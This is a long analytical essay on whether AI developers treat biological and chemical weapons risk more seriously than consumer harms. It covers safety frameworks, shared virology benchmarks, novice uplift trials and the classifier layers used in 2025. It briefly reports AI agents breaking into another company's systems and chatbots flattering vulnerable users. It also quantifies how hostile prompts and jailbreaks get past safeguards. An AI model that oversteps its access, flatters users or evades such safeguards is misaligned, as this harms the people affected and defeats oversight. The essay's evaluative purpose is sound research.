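# Do AI developers treat biological and chemical weapons risk more seriously than consumer-facing failures?

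## What is compared and what would count as evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies that build the most capable AI models test whether those models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and promise stronger protections if the results are worrying. Some AI developers have also repeated rivals' well-publicised mistakes in the products they sell to the public, such as chatbots that flatter vulnerable users or image generators that produce sexualised pictures of real people. Does repeating a publicly known failure in a consumer product predict how a developer will act when a failure could kill thousands?

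Software companies mostly learn by releasing products and fixing them. When a chatbot misbehaves, users complain and engineers change it, which stops the harm from growing, however bad it was for the people it reached. A released pathogen can't be fixed this way. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves its closest scrutiny for dangers whose harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be undone. Nobody can wait for the first failure of that kind to find out which developers are careful, so people look at how developers have behaved so far, which is most visible in their consumer products.

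That record may reflect carelessness throughout the company, since the same executives, facing the same rivals and launch dates, decide about both kinds of risk. Or developers may reserve most of their care for risks where a mistake would do the most harm, in which case a sloppy chatbot launch is poor evidence of how they handle a model that can answer advanced virology questions.

### The vocabulary

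CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons include nerve gas, and biological weapons include pathogens prepared for release. Most CBRN safeguards in AI concern biology and chemistry. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into a category for further research, partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

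*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it, where "without it" usually means with internet access only. If novices complete a laboratory procedure more often with a chatbot than with a search engine, the difference is uplift.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives people with only basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with what was possible using the tools available in 2021, before current chatbots existed.

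A *safety framework* is a published policy that links thresholds to tests and safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first written in September 2023, is one example. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, describes the original as a set of if-then commitments under which the company must introduce stricter protections if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

One of those protections is the *classifier*, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks or flags those in a forbidden category. To meet its own standard on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers for both the input and the output of its models. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot might write threats against a user's neighbour because the user presented the request as film dialogue.

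### Where developers draw the line

Developers separate catastrophic from ordinary harm in their frameworks. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same economic threshold but described the human toll without giving a number, as severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals".

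The 2025 definition excludes nearly all harms from consumer products. A chatbot that helped drive ten of its users to suicide would fall far below the threshold, as would an image tool that humiliated ten thousand people, unless humiliation counts as a grave injury. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its wider safety work covers many of these harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. But these harms fall outside the framework's own procedure, which consists of capability tests before release, a written report on safeguards, and a review by an internal Safety Advisory Group whose recommendations the company's leadership can accept or reject.

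Severity is only one of OpenAI's five conditions. A danger must also be plausible, measurable, new (existing tools could not already cause it at that scale or cost), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that such a policy applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. His objection also complicates the comparison with consumer products. OpenAI has promised most where the stakes are high and testing is feasible, so either the stakes or the feasibility of testing could explain a difference in its conduct.

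OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a category of risk but dropped it in April 2025, saying it did not fit these criteria. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) noted that this meant monitoring how people use the models after release. The change therefore moved much of the checking from before release to after it, which is how companies handle most consumer harms. In the same passage, OpenAI listed its research on models and users' emotional well-being, which is also outside the framework.

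Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classifies risks differently. It names harmful manipulation, CBRN and cyberattacks as the three areas of misuse that could lead to severe harm, and sets Critical Capability Levels for each. A lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, covers significant but less severe risks from CBRN, AI that speeds up AI research, and misaligned models, but does not yet cover manipulation. Google leaves other risks to its general practices on responsible AI.

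OpenAI now uses more than one threshold for harm. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The threshold in that document includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a sum hundreds of times smaller than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation again, although OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

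Even these wider lists would miss most consumer failures. Google is concerned with people who misuse a model's manipulative abilities to cause large-scale harm, and OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference. When a chatbot tells a lonely user what he wants to hear, no third party is misusing it, and the harm builds up over many conversations, so it is hard to see as a single incident.

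These categories may change again. After its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The categories are still in use so far. The system card for GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still rates the model "High" in biology and chemistry.

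### Three meanings of convergence

People who say that rival developers have converged on biological safeguards may mean that the developers have the same written policies, do the same things, or get the same results.

The evidence for shared wording is good. Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Anthropic has an interest in claiming such influence, but OpenAI partly supports the claim. In footnotes to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta informed its five criteria.

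Similar wording in companies' safety policies is weak evidence that their practices are similar. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, while Google requires safeguards that bring it to an acceptable level and acknowledges that its assessments involve some subjective judgement. Two companies could adopt either standard and build quite different protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for "High" models very vague and says it is unclear what degree of assurance would meet it. Anthropic says some other companies have deployed classifiers against bioweapons content much like its own, which is better evidence of shared practice.

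Shared results would mean that a person with bad intentions gets equally little help from every model. Public safety depends on shared results because such a person can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Google says its own measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Companies with the same practices can still get different results, since one company's classifier may stop most jailbreaks and another's very few.

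The comparison is fair only if it uses the same kind of evidence for both risks. Nearly every developer's terms of use prohibit abusive or sexualised content, so developers' written policies agree on consumer harms as well as on weapons. Anyone who judges weapons safeguards by written policies but consumer products by their outputs will conclude that higher stakes change developers' behaviour, whether or not they do.

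### Four questions for every case

If higher stakes change how developers behave, a developer should act on a test result or forecast before anyone has been hurt and without outside pressure. A response that came only after press coverage, a lawsuit or a regulator's letter counts against the idea. California and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks, so a step that a company took voluntarily in 2023 or 2025 is better evidence of its motives than the same step taken under a legal duty in 2026.

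Developers' response times should be measured from comparable starting points. For a weapons safeguard, that is the first test result that gave reason for concern. For a consumer failure, it is the day the developer knew of the problem or could have known of it from a rival's product. If protections were in place on the day of release, while the evidence was still uncertain, that would support the stakes explanation. OpenAI makes a similar commitment to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

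*Did rivals adopt the measure?* The most informative case is a competitor that adopts a costly measure although nothing has gone wrong with its own product. In consumer products, the equivalent is a competitor that sees another company's scandal and fixes the same weakness before having a scandal of its own. Rivals can also lead a developer to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment, finds that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than that rival.

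*Did it last once it began to hurt the business?* This test is the hardest of the four to pass and probably the most informative. Safeguards use money and computing power, block some legitimate users, and can delay a launch while a competitor goes ahead. Anthropic reports that the protections it activated in 2025 came at a reasonable cost to the company, but warns that this may not hold for more capable models. An outsider can learn about a developer's priorities from whether it keeps or quietly withdraws a safeguard that loses it customers or delays a launch by months, but learns little when it keeps one that barely affects the business.

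The evidence supports the view that stakes drive developers' behavior only if developers treat biological and chemical weapons risk differently from consumer-facing failures. Responding quickly to every problem shows that a company is well run, while a company that drops every safeguard under pressure isn't responding to stakes. The best comparisons look at how one company handled both kinds of risk at about the same time, because its leadership and finances were the same for both. Even then, law, cost, product incentives and the nature of the problem can lead a company to treat the two risks differently, which can be mistaken for an effect of stakes.

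### Harms that happened and harms that have not

Consumer-facing failures become known after they happen, through screenshots, lawsuits by users or their families, and journalists' counts of cases. The public usually cannot see the failures that developers prevented, so the record overstates how badly companies do with ordinary products.

Weapons safeguards have the reverse problem, because developers announce them but outsiders must judge most of them without an attack to test them against. OpenAI accepts this when it writes that some risks may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred. The absence of an attack is weak evidence that safeguards work. Suppose that, without safeguards, an AI-assisted biological attack would occur about once in twenty years. The chance of two years without an attack would then be roughly 90 per cent if the safeguards were useless and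 100 per cent if they were perfect. The twenty-year figure is invented, but any similarly low rate gives much the same answer.

Tests of the models fill only part of the gap. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

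A fair assessment has to compare jailbreaks that got past a weapons classifier with abusive images that got past a content filter. It also has to compare the checks a company ran before releasing a model that is strong in biology with those it ran before releasing a companion chatbot.

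## Biological tests that rival developers share

Developers test their models' biological abilities in at least five ways. The tests get slower and more expensive as they get closer to what an attacker would have to do. Rival developers mostly share the cheap tests, but they have also jointly supported an expensive one, a laboratory trial with 153 novices.

### From quiz questions to laboratory work

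The easiest tests to run are multiple-choice questions about facts, which a computer can ask and grade. One public set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests of eight developers and thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. OpenAI's model o1 scored about 87 per cent on WMDP, against 60 per cent for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). A low score is reassuring because a model can't teach theory it doesn't know, but a high score is little evidence of danger, since a good library holds most of the same facts.

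Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the cause or the next step. Experts write them from their own experience, so the answers are hard to find online. A model that does well can provide some of the knowledge that people normally learn from colleagues in the lab. But a novice might still not know what to ask, fail to recognise a wrong answer, or lack the skill to follow a right one.

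In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely to see whether it gives dangerous help. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions. They found that a refusal sometimes still contained useful information, which a multiple-choice test would have missed. But the finding depends on three people's judgement and gives no score to compare with another company's model.

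Planning trials measure what people can do with a model. Some participants use the model and others only the internet, and graders compare their written plans. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes one such trial. These trials measure uplift directly, but only in written plans. They have also been small. Earlier uplift studies had around eight to ten participants, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

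Only a laboratory trial can show whether novices can do the hands-on work. Such a trial takes months and uses harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. If the organisers provide the laboratory, the trial can't show whether an attacker could get the equipment or avoid attention.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. They worked with 57 expert virologists to produce 322 troubleshooting questions, many of which include an image. The test covers methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, and leaves out openly hazardous material.

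Each question lists several statements, and candidates score only if they pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They answered questions in their own specialities that they had not helped to write or review, and averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

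The strict scoring makes the virologists look worse than they are. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74 per cent of the time. If the judgements are independent, the virologist gets all five right only 22 per cent of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 85 per cent of the time gets all five right 44 per cent of the time. The model can therefore score twice as high as the virologist while being only 11 percentage points more accurate on each statement.

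Models improved quickly before the test appeared and have continued to improve since. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold. On the full test, SecureBio measured 52.0 per cent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 per cent for the next model, which was released to selected organisations in June 2026. Both models scored higher than every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had. The VCT can still rank models against each other, but it no longer provides a higher human score to compare them with.

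### Who uses the same tests

TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which described the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks. Mueller and Donoughe run SecureBio's AI work, so they have an interest in the claim. A company can also cite a test without publishing a score.

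SecureBio has since built other tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has similar questions about a few pathogens of special concern, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general laboratory methods, and World-Class Bio tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Other developers have begun to use these tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's results on the HPCT and the text-only part of the VCT.

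Some outside organisations help write developers' tests, and some test the models directly. *SecureBio*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the organisation SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science as co-developers of Anthropic's long virology tasks. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off.

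| Developer | Shared tests | Outside organisations | Difference in method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | VCT; LAB-Bench, a set of research questions | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science as co-developers | Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the HPCT | *SecureBio*; Anthropic; SecureBio |
| OpenAI | VCT, HPCT and SecureBio's two other question sets | SecureBio as tester before release | Full VCT with images; content filters off | SecureBio |
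| Google DeepMind | WMDP; VCT | SecureBio as tester of Gemini 3.1 Pro | In 2025, about 80% of its biology tests were automatically graded questions | Ho and Berg; SecureBio |
| Meta | Cites SecureBio's tests | SecureBio as author | Ran its own written uplift trial on Llama 3 | Mueller and Donoughe; Ho and Berg |
| xAI | Cites SecureBio's tests | SecureBio as author | No known published biology testing by June 2025 | Mueller and Donoughe; Ho and Berg |
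| Beam's developer | VCT; HPCT | SecureBio as author | Text-only part of the VCT | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Government bodies test models too. The UK AI Security Institute assessed five models from major developers in May 2024, but Ho and Berg note that some outside assessments withhold the models' names, so they can't be used to compare companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has given SecureBio a biology research contract, so the same small group of specialists now works for both the companies and a government that tests their models.

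Scores from tests with the same name can still be hard to compare. The Beam report warns against treating its text-only VCT result as a result for the whole test, since many of the original questions depend on an image. Refusals also affect scores. Counting them as wrong answers can understate a cautious model's knowledge, while dropping them bases the score only on the questions the model answered, which may be easier or harder than the rest. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent of the HPCT questions, while the GPT-5.5 version it tested refused almost none.

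Even SecureBio's figures for the same model can differ. It measured a pre-release GPT-5.5 at 53.2 per cent on World-Class Bio. It later reported 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59 per cent for the older model. A different version of GPT-5.5 or different software around it could explain the gap. A reader comparing two companies' system cards could easily mistake a gap that size for a real difference between their models.

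SecureBio also runs a shared test of safeguards, BioTIER, which checks whether a model refuses high-risk biology requests and answers harmless ones. The best models refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested after its limited release, refused 66 per cent, although it answered 99 per cent of the harmless ones correctly. Developers can therefore accept the same tests and still release models that offer quite different protection.

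SecureBio published that result although it depends on developers for access and some of its income. It licenses its tests to several of them and has received grants from the Frontier Model Forum. Ho and Berg argue that outside testers may deserve more trust than developers, who have a reason to test too little and avoid the burden of extra safeguards. SecureBio's unflattering figure for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that its ties to developers haven't kept it from publishing bad results, though outsiders can't know what else it might have published without those ties.

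### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public laboratory trial tested whether a chatbot with such scores can help a beginner carry out experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the work itself.

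The five tasks together used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them.

These numbers are too small to support many conclusions. The researchers sized the trial expecting about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the internet group to finish. Because so few people succeeded, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial does show that AI didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, even in a well-stocked laboratory.

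The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider and significant. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

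The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. If ten novices in a hundred would succeed without AI, 14 might succeed with it. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a lower chance of success, no effect and more than a doubling. They put the probability that AI helped at least a little at about 86 per cent.

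Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because people learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading a description.

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the study. These companies might have welcomed a finding of no effect, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and graded samples without knowing who had used AI, so a funder would have had little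 room to influence the result.

The companies' support for this trial is better evidence of shared concern than their use of a common question set. They supported it even though it took months, could have produced an alarming result about their own products, and was meant to assess a kind of attack that nobody had yet carried out.

### Novices at a screen

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and two universities, reported a far larger effect in the same month. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, switching from task to task between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, did the computing tasks, and most did only one task under one condition.

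The study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. On the HPCT, AI raised novices' score from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent, again above the experts' score. The experts still outscored novices with AI on molecular biology.

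Both studies used models from mid-2025, so progress in AI can't explain why their results differ so much. The difference in tasks probably explains most of it. A participant answering a written question can copy what the model says, but one working with living cells has to do the lab work by hand. On most of the written tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who had its help.

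Written tests also leave out part of the novice's work. An expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right technical terms, so it is easy to put to a chatbot. A beginner in a laboratory may see only that the cells have died. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. In their trial, models often gave wrong advice on one of the harder tasks, and AI users did no better than other participants at choosing the right materials.

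One result from the screen study fits this explanation. On a long virology task, the AI group scored 53.4 per cent and the internet group 58.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key research paper, so AI had less to add. They also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, which makes the comparison less reliable.

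The screen study has other weaknesses. Ten people produced all the answers to the written questions, and some participants had experience in testing or prompting AI models, which a typical novice lacks. As in the laboratory trial, everyone knew whether they were using AI. The study still gives good evidence that chatbots made expert knowledge much easier to obtain, but it can't show how much of that knowledge a novice could put to use.

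Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly slow misuse, because 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. This overstates the evidence, since tests such as the VCT leave out openly hazardous material and a well-designed safeguard might rightly have allowed many of the questions.

### What a high score proves

Sceptics think that tests like these provide little evidence about weapons risk. Ho and Berg set out two of their objections. The first is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words. The second is that an attacker would need a laboratory and supplies, which are expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. The laboratory trial supports the first objection, since 95 per cent of the novices with AI failed to finish the core tasks even though the organisers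 provided the laboratory.

That result also casts doubt on some of the strongest warnings, such as AI Frontiers' 2025 argument that public access to expert-level virology advice raises the risk of an attack by orders of magnitude. AI Frontiers reasoned that hundreds of millions of people now have skills that a few hundred virologists had before. But a person who can get good written answers from a chatbot about a failed experiment is still far from having a virologist's skills.

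Outsiders also struggle to judge the tests that developers keep private. In Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, people using only the internet scored 25 per cent, and the company set one threshold for concern at five times that level. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125 per cent, and that the company didn't explain in the system card whether scores could exceed 100. Developers have good reason to hide dangerous details, but the range of a scoring scale is unlikely to be dangerous.

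In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a common standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used this standard to examine the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it counts among the most detailed. Better reporting would help outsiders compare companies, but it can't make a written test measure practical skill.

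Developers can justify precautions without proving that their models enable attacks. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4, it said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The company later described this kind of situation as a "zone of ambiguity", in which easy tests can no longer rule out the risk.

Ho and Berg largely accept this reasoning. They conclude that the tests give no strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in acting. Both can be true because strong evidence may come only from an attack. Some of the sceptics' objections are also weaker than they look. Ho and Berg note that virologists don't generally rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. Good advice might matter more for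 a trained person with a laboratory than it did for the novices in Massachusetts.

The same uncertainty now applies to a more dangerous level of capability. According to an unofficial copy of its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that its newest models had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The laboratory trial can't settle that question either, because it tested beginners using models from 2025.

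### Tests for consumer harms

A comparable test for consumer products would have an outside body put the same difficult conversations to rival chatbots and publish the results on one scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports the company's own tests of how its models respond to signs of self-harm, with separate tests for users under 18 that cover risks such as emotional reliance and eating disorders. OpenAI builds many of these tests from difficult conversations with its own users and judges the answers by its own policies. The results show that Astra did better than OpenAI's previous model, but not whether it is safer than Claude or Gemini. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

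These tests are an advance on 2025, when OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released an update that flattered users. The system card shows that a leading developer measures these harms with its own private tests, while an outside group tests its models on biology using a measure shared across developers. One company's card can't show that the industry had no shared consumer test.

The difference arises partly because virologists can agree on the right answer to a laboratory question, while companies disagree about how affectionate a chatbot should be. User conversations are also private, so a developer can't simply hand them to a rival. Yet few people would defend a chatbot that encourages suicide, and testers can see that failure in the conversation, without an eight-week laboratory study. In that respect, a shared test of consumer harms should be easier to build than a test of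 weapons risk.

Product incentives may explain more of developers' willingness to share biology question sets. A high score on a virology test is a warning, but it also advertises a model's scientific ability. The Beam report notes that its model came first of 13 on the HPCT and among the best on the VCT. No company would want to advertise that its chatbot ranked highest for flattery. Sharing biology question sets is therefore weak evidence that higher stakes change developers' behaviour. OpenAI's decision to let SecureBio test its models with the filters off is stronger evidence, because the findings could embarrass the company or delay a launch.

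## Stronger biological safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2025

In mid-2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each launched a model with stronger protections against biological misuse than they had used before. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. Each company had the protections running at launch, although none claimed to have shown that its model needed them.

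### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing one model earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That model fell far enough below the company's threshold to be released under its ordinary protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). But it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected a successor to come near the threshold or cross it. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic therefore decided to give its next top model the stronger ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and start improving them early.

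A model crosses Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using CBRN weapons. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background.

The test results for Opus 4 were mixed. In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had calculated that the risk would remain acceptable up to 2.8 times, so the model passed on that measure, but the company thought the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

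That was reasonable for such a small trial. Each average had a margin of error of 13 points. If both averages were off by the full margin, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, which is above the company's fivefold threshold for concern.

Other tests also gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent as ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80 per cent as requiring it. Opus 4, with five attempts at each, scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well short of the 27 that would have worried the company. Biosecurity staff from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found critical errors that would have stopped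 many people from succeeding.

Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. It did conclude that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model announced alongside Opus 4, didn't need ASL-3. People using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as much as the internet group, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. The different standards for the two models suggest that the tests influenced the decision.

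### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent could browse websites, run code and do multi-step research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

OpenAI argued that small improvements add up. It considered its earlier models about to reach the High threshold, and the new one was slightly better. A company that judged each improvement separately might never see a reason to act, even as its models went from well below the threshold to well above it.

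The improvement was small on most tests. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions, where all of them beat the average human score of 40 per cent. It set a new high on questions about faulty laboratory protocols but scored below the median PhD scientist's 42 per cent. SecureBio found it roughly level with the company's o3 model, except on tasks that required finding and combining several sources. On ten such questions from World-Class Bio, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the agent in this comparison.

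Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no refusal training. They thought it would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. A beginner would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, so these findings were as much evidence against a High rating as for one. The company also decided to guard against direct help to experts before launch, although its threshold did not require that.

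### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

A model reaches Google's threshold, CBRN Uplift Level 1, if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The help must make that actor substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event than someone without generative AI. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to flag models that may be getting close to Level 1.

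Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold, but that the company needed more study to decide whether it had reached the Critical Capability Level itself. Google based this mainly on the model's general abilities and on the opinions of 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company. The experts tried out attack scenarios, then estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that the model helped substantially more than web searches at some stages. Google published no figures from this survey, so outsiders can't tell how far the experts agreed or how large they thought the effect was.

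The other evidence was less alarming. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test Google reported. Its longer answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they didn't consistently help a user through all the difficult steps. Outside testers, whom Google did not name, found some answers specific enough to act on and others with errors that only an expert would notice.

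### How the layers work

The three companies protected these models in broadly the same way, with several layers that a dangerous request would have to get past.

The first layer is the model's training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to discuss dual-use biology only in general terms. It then tested the model with the other layers off, using difficult prompts from people with PhDs relevant to biosafety who had tried to make the model misbehave. The model responded safely 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for the earlier o4-mini.

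Classifiers are the second layer. To build its own, Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" describing prohibited uses, uses that may be legitimate but bear on weapons, and plainly harmless uses. It then generated artificial prompts and answers for each group and trained language models on them to tell the groups apart. These models run during the conversation and can stop an answer. The CBRN-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic says in a footnote that the classifiers at first dealt only with biological ones.

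OpenAI screened biological content in two stages. A fast classifier checked whether the content concerned biology. If it did, a slower reasoning model decided what kind of biological content it was and whether the user could see it. This saved computing power because the slower model didn't have to run on unrelated requests, such as those for recipes or train times. The system checked the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer.

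OpenAI published test results for both stages. The first caught 96 per cent of biology content, and the second caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set of examples. As a rough estimate, the model itself would answer about 121 of 1,000 hostile prompts unsafely, and the two stages together would catch roughly 97 of those answers and let 24 through. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that prompts that get an unsafe answer from the model are no more likely than others to get past the classifiers, and people who write jailbreaks try to beat both. The figures also come from different test sets.

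All three companies assume that one answer is not enough to build a weapon. If it were, twenty-four answers would be a poor result. They expect an attacker to need help with many questions over weeks or months. A trick that works once is therefore of little use, and the attacker needs a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in the field. Anthropic built its protections to make such jailbreaks rare and says it did not try to block every isolated fact.

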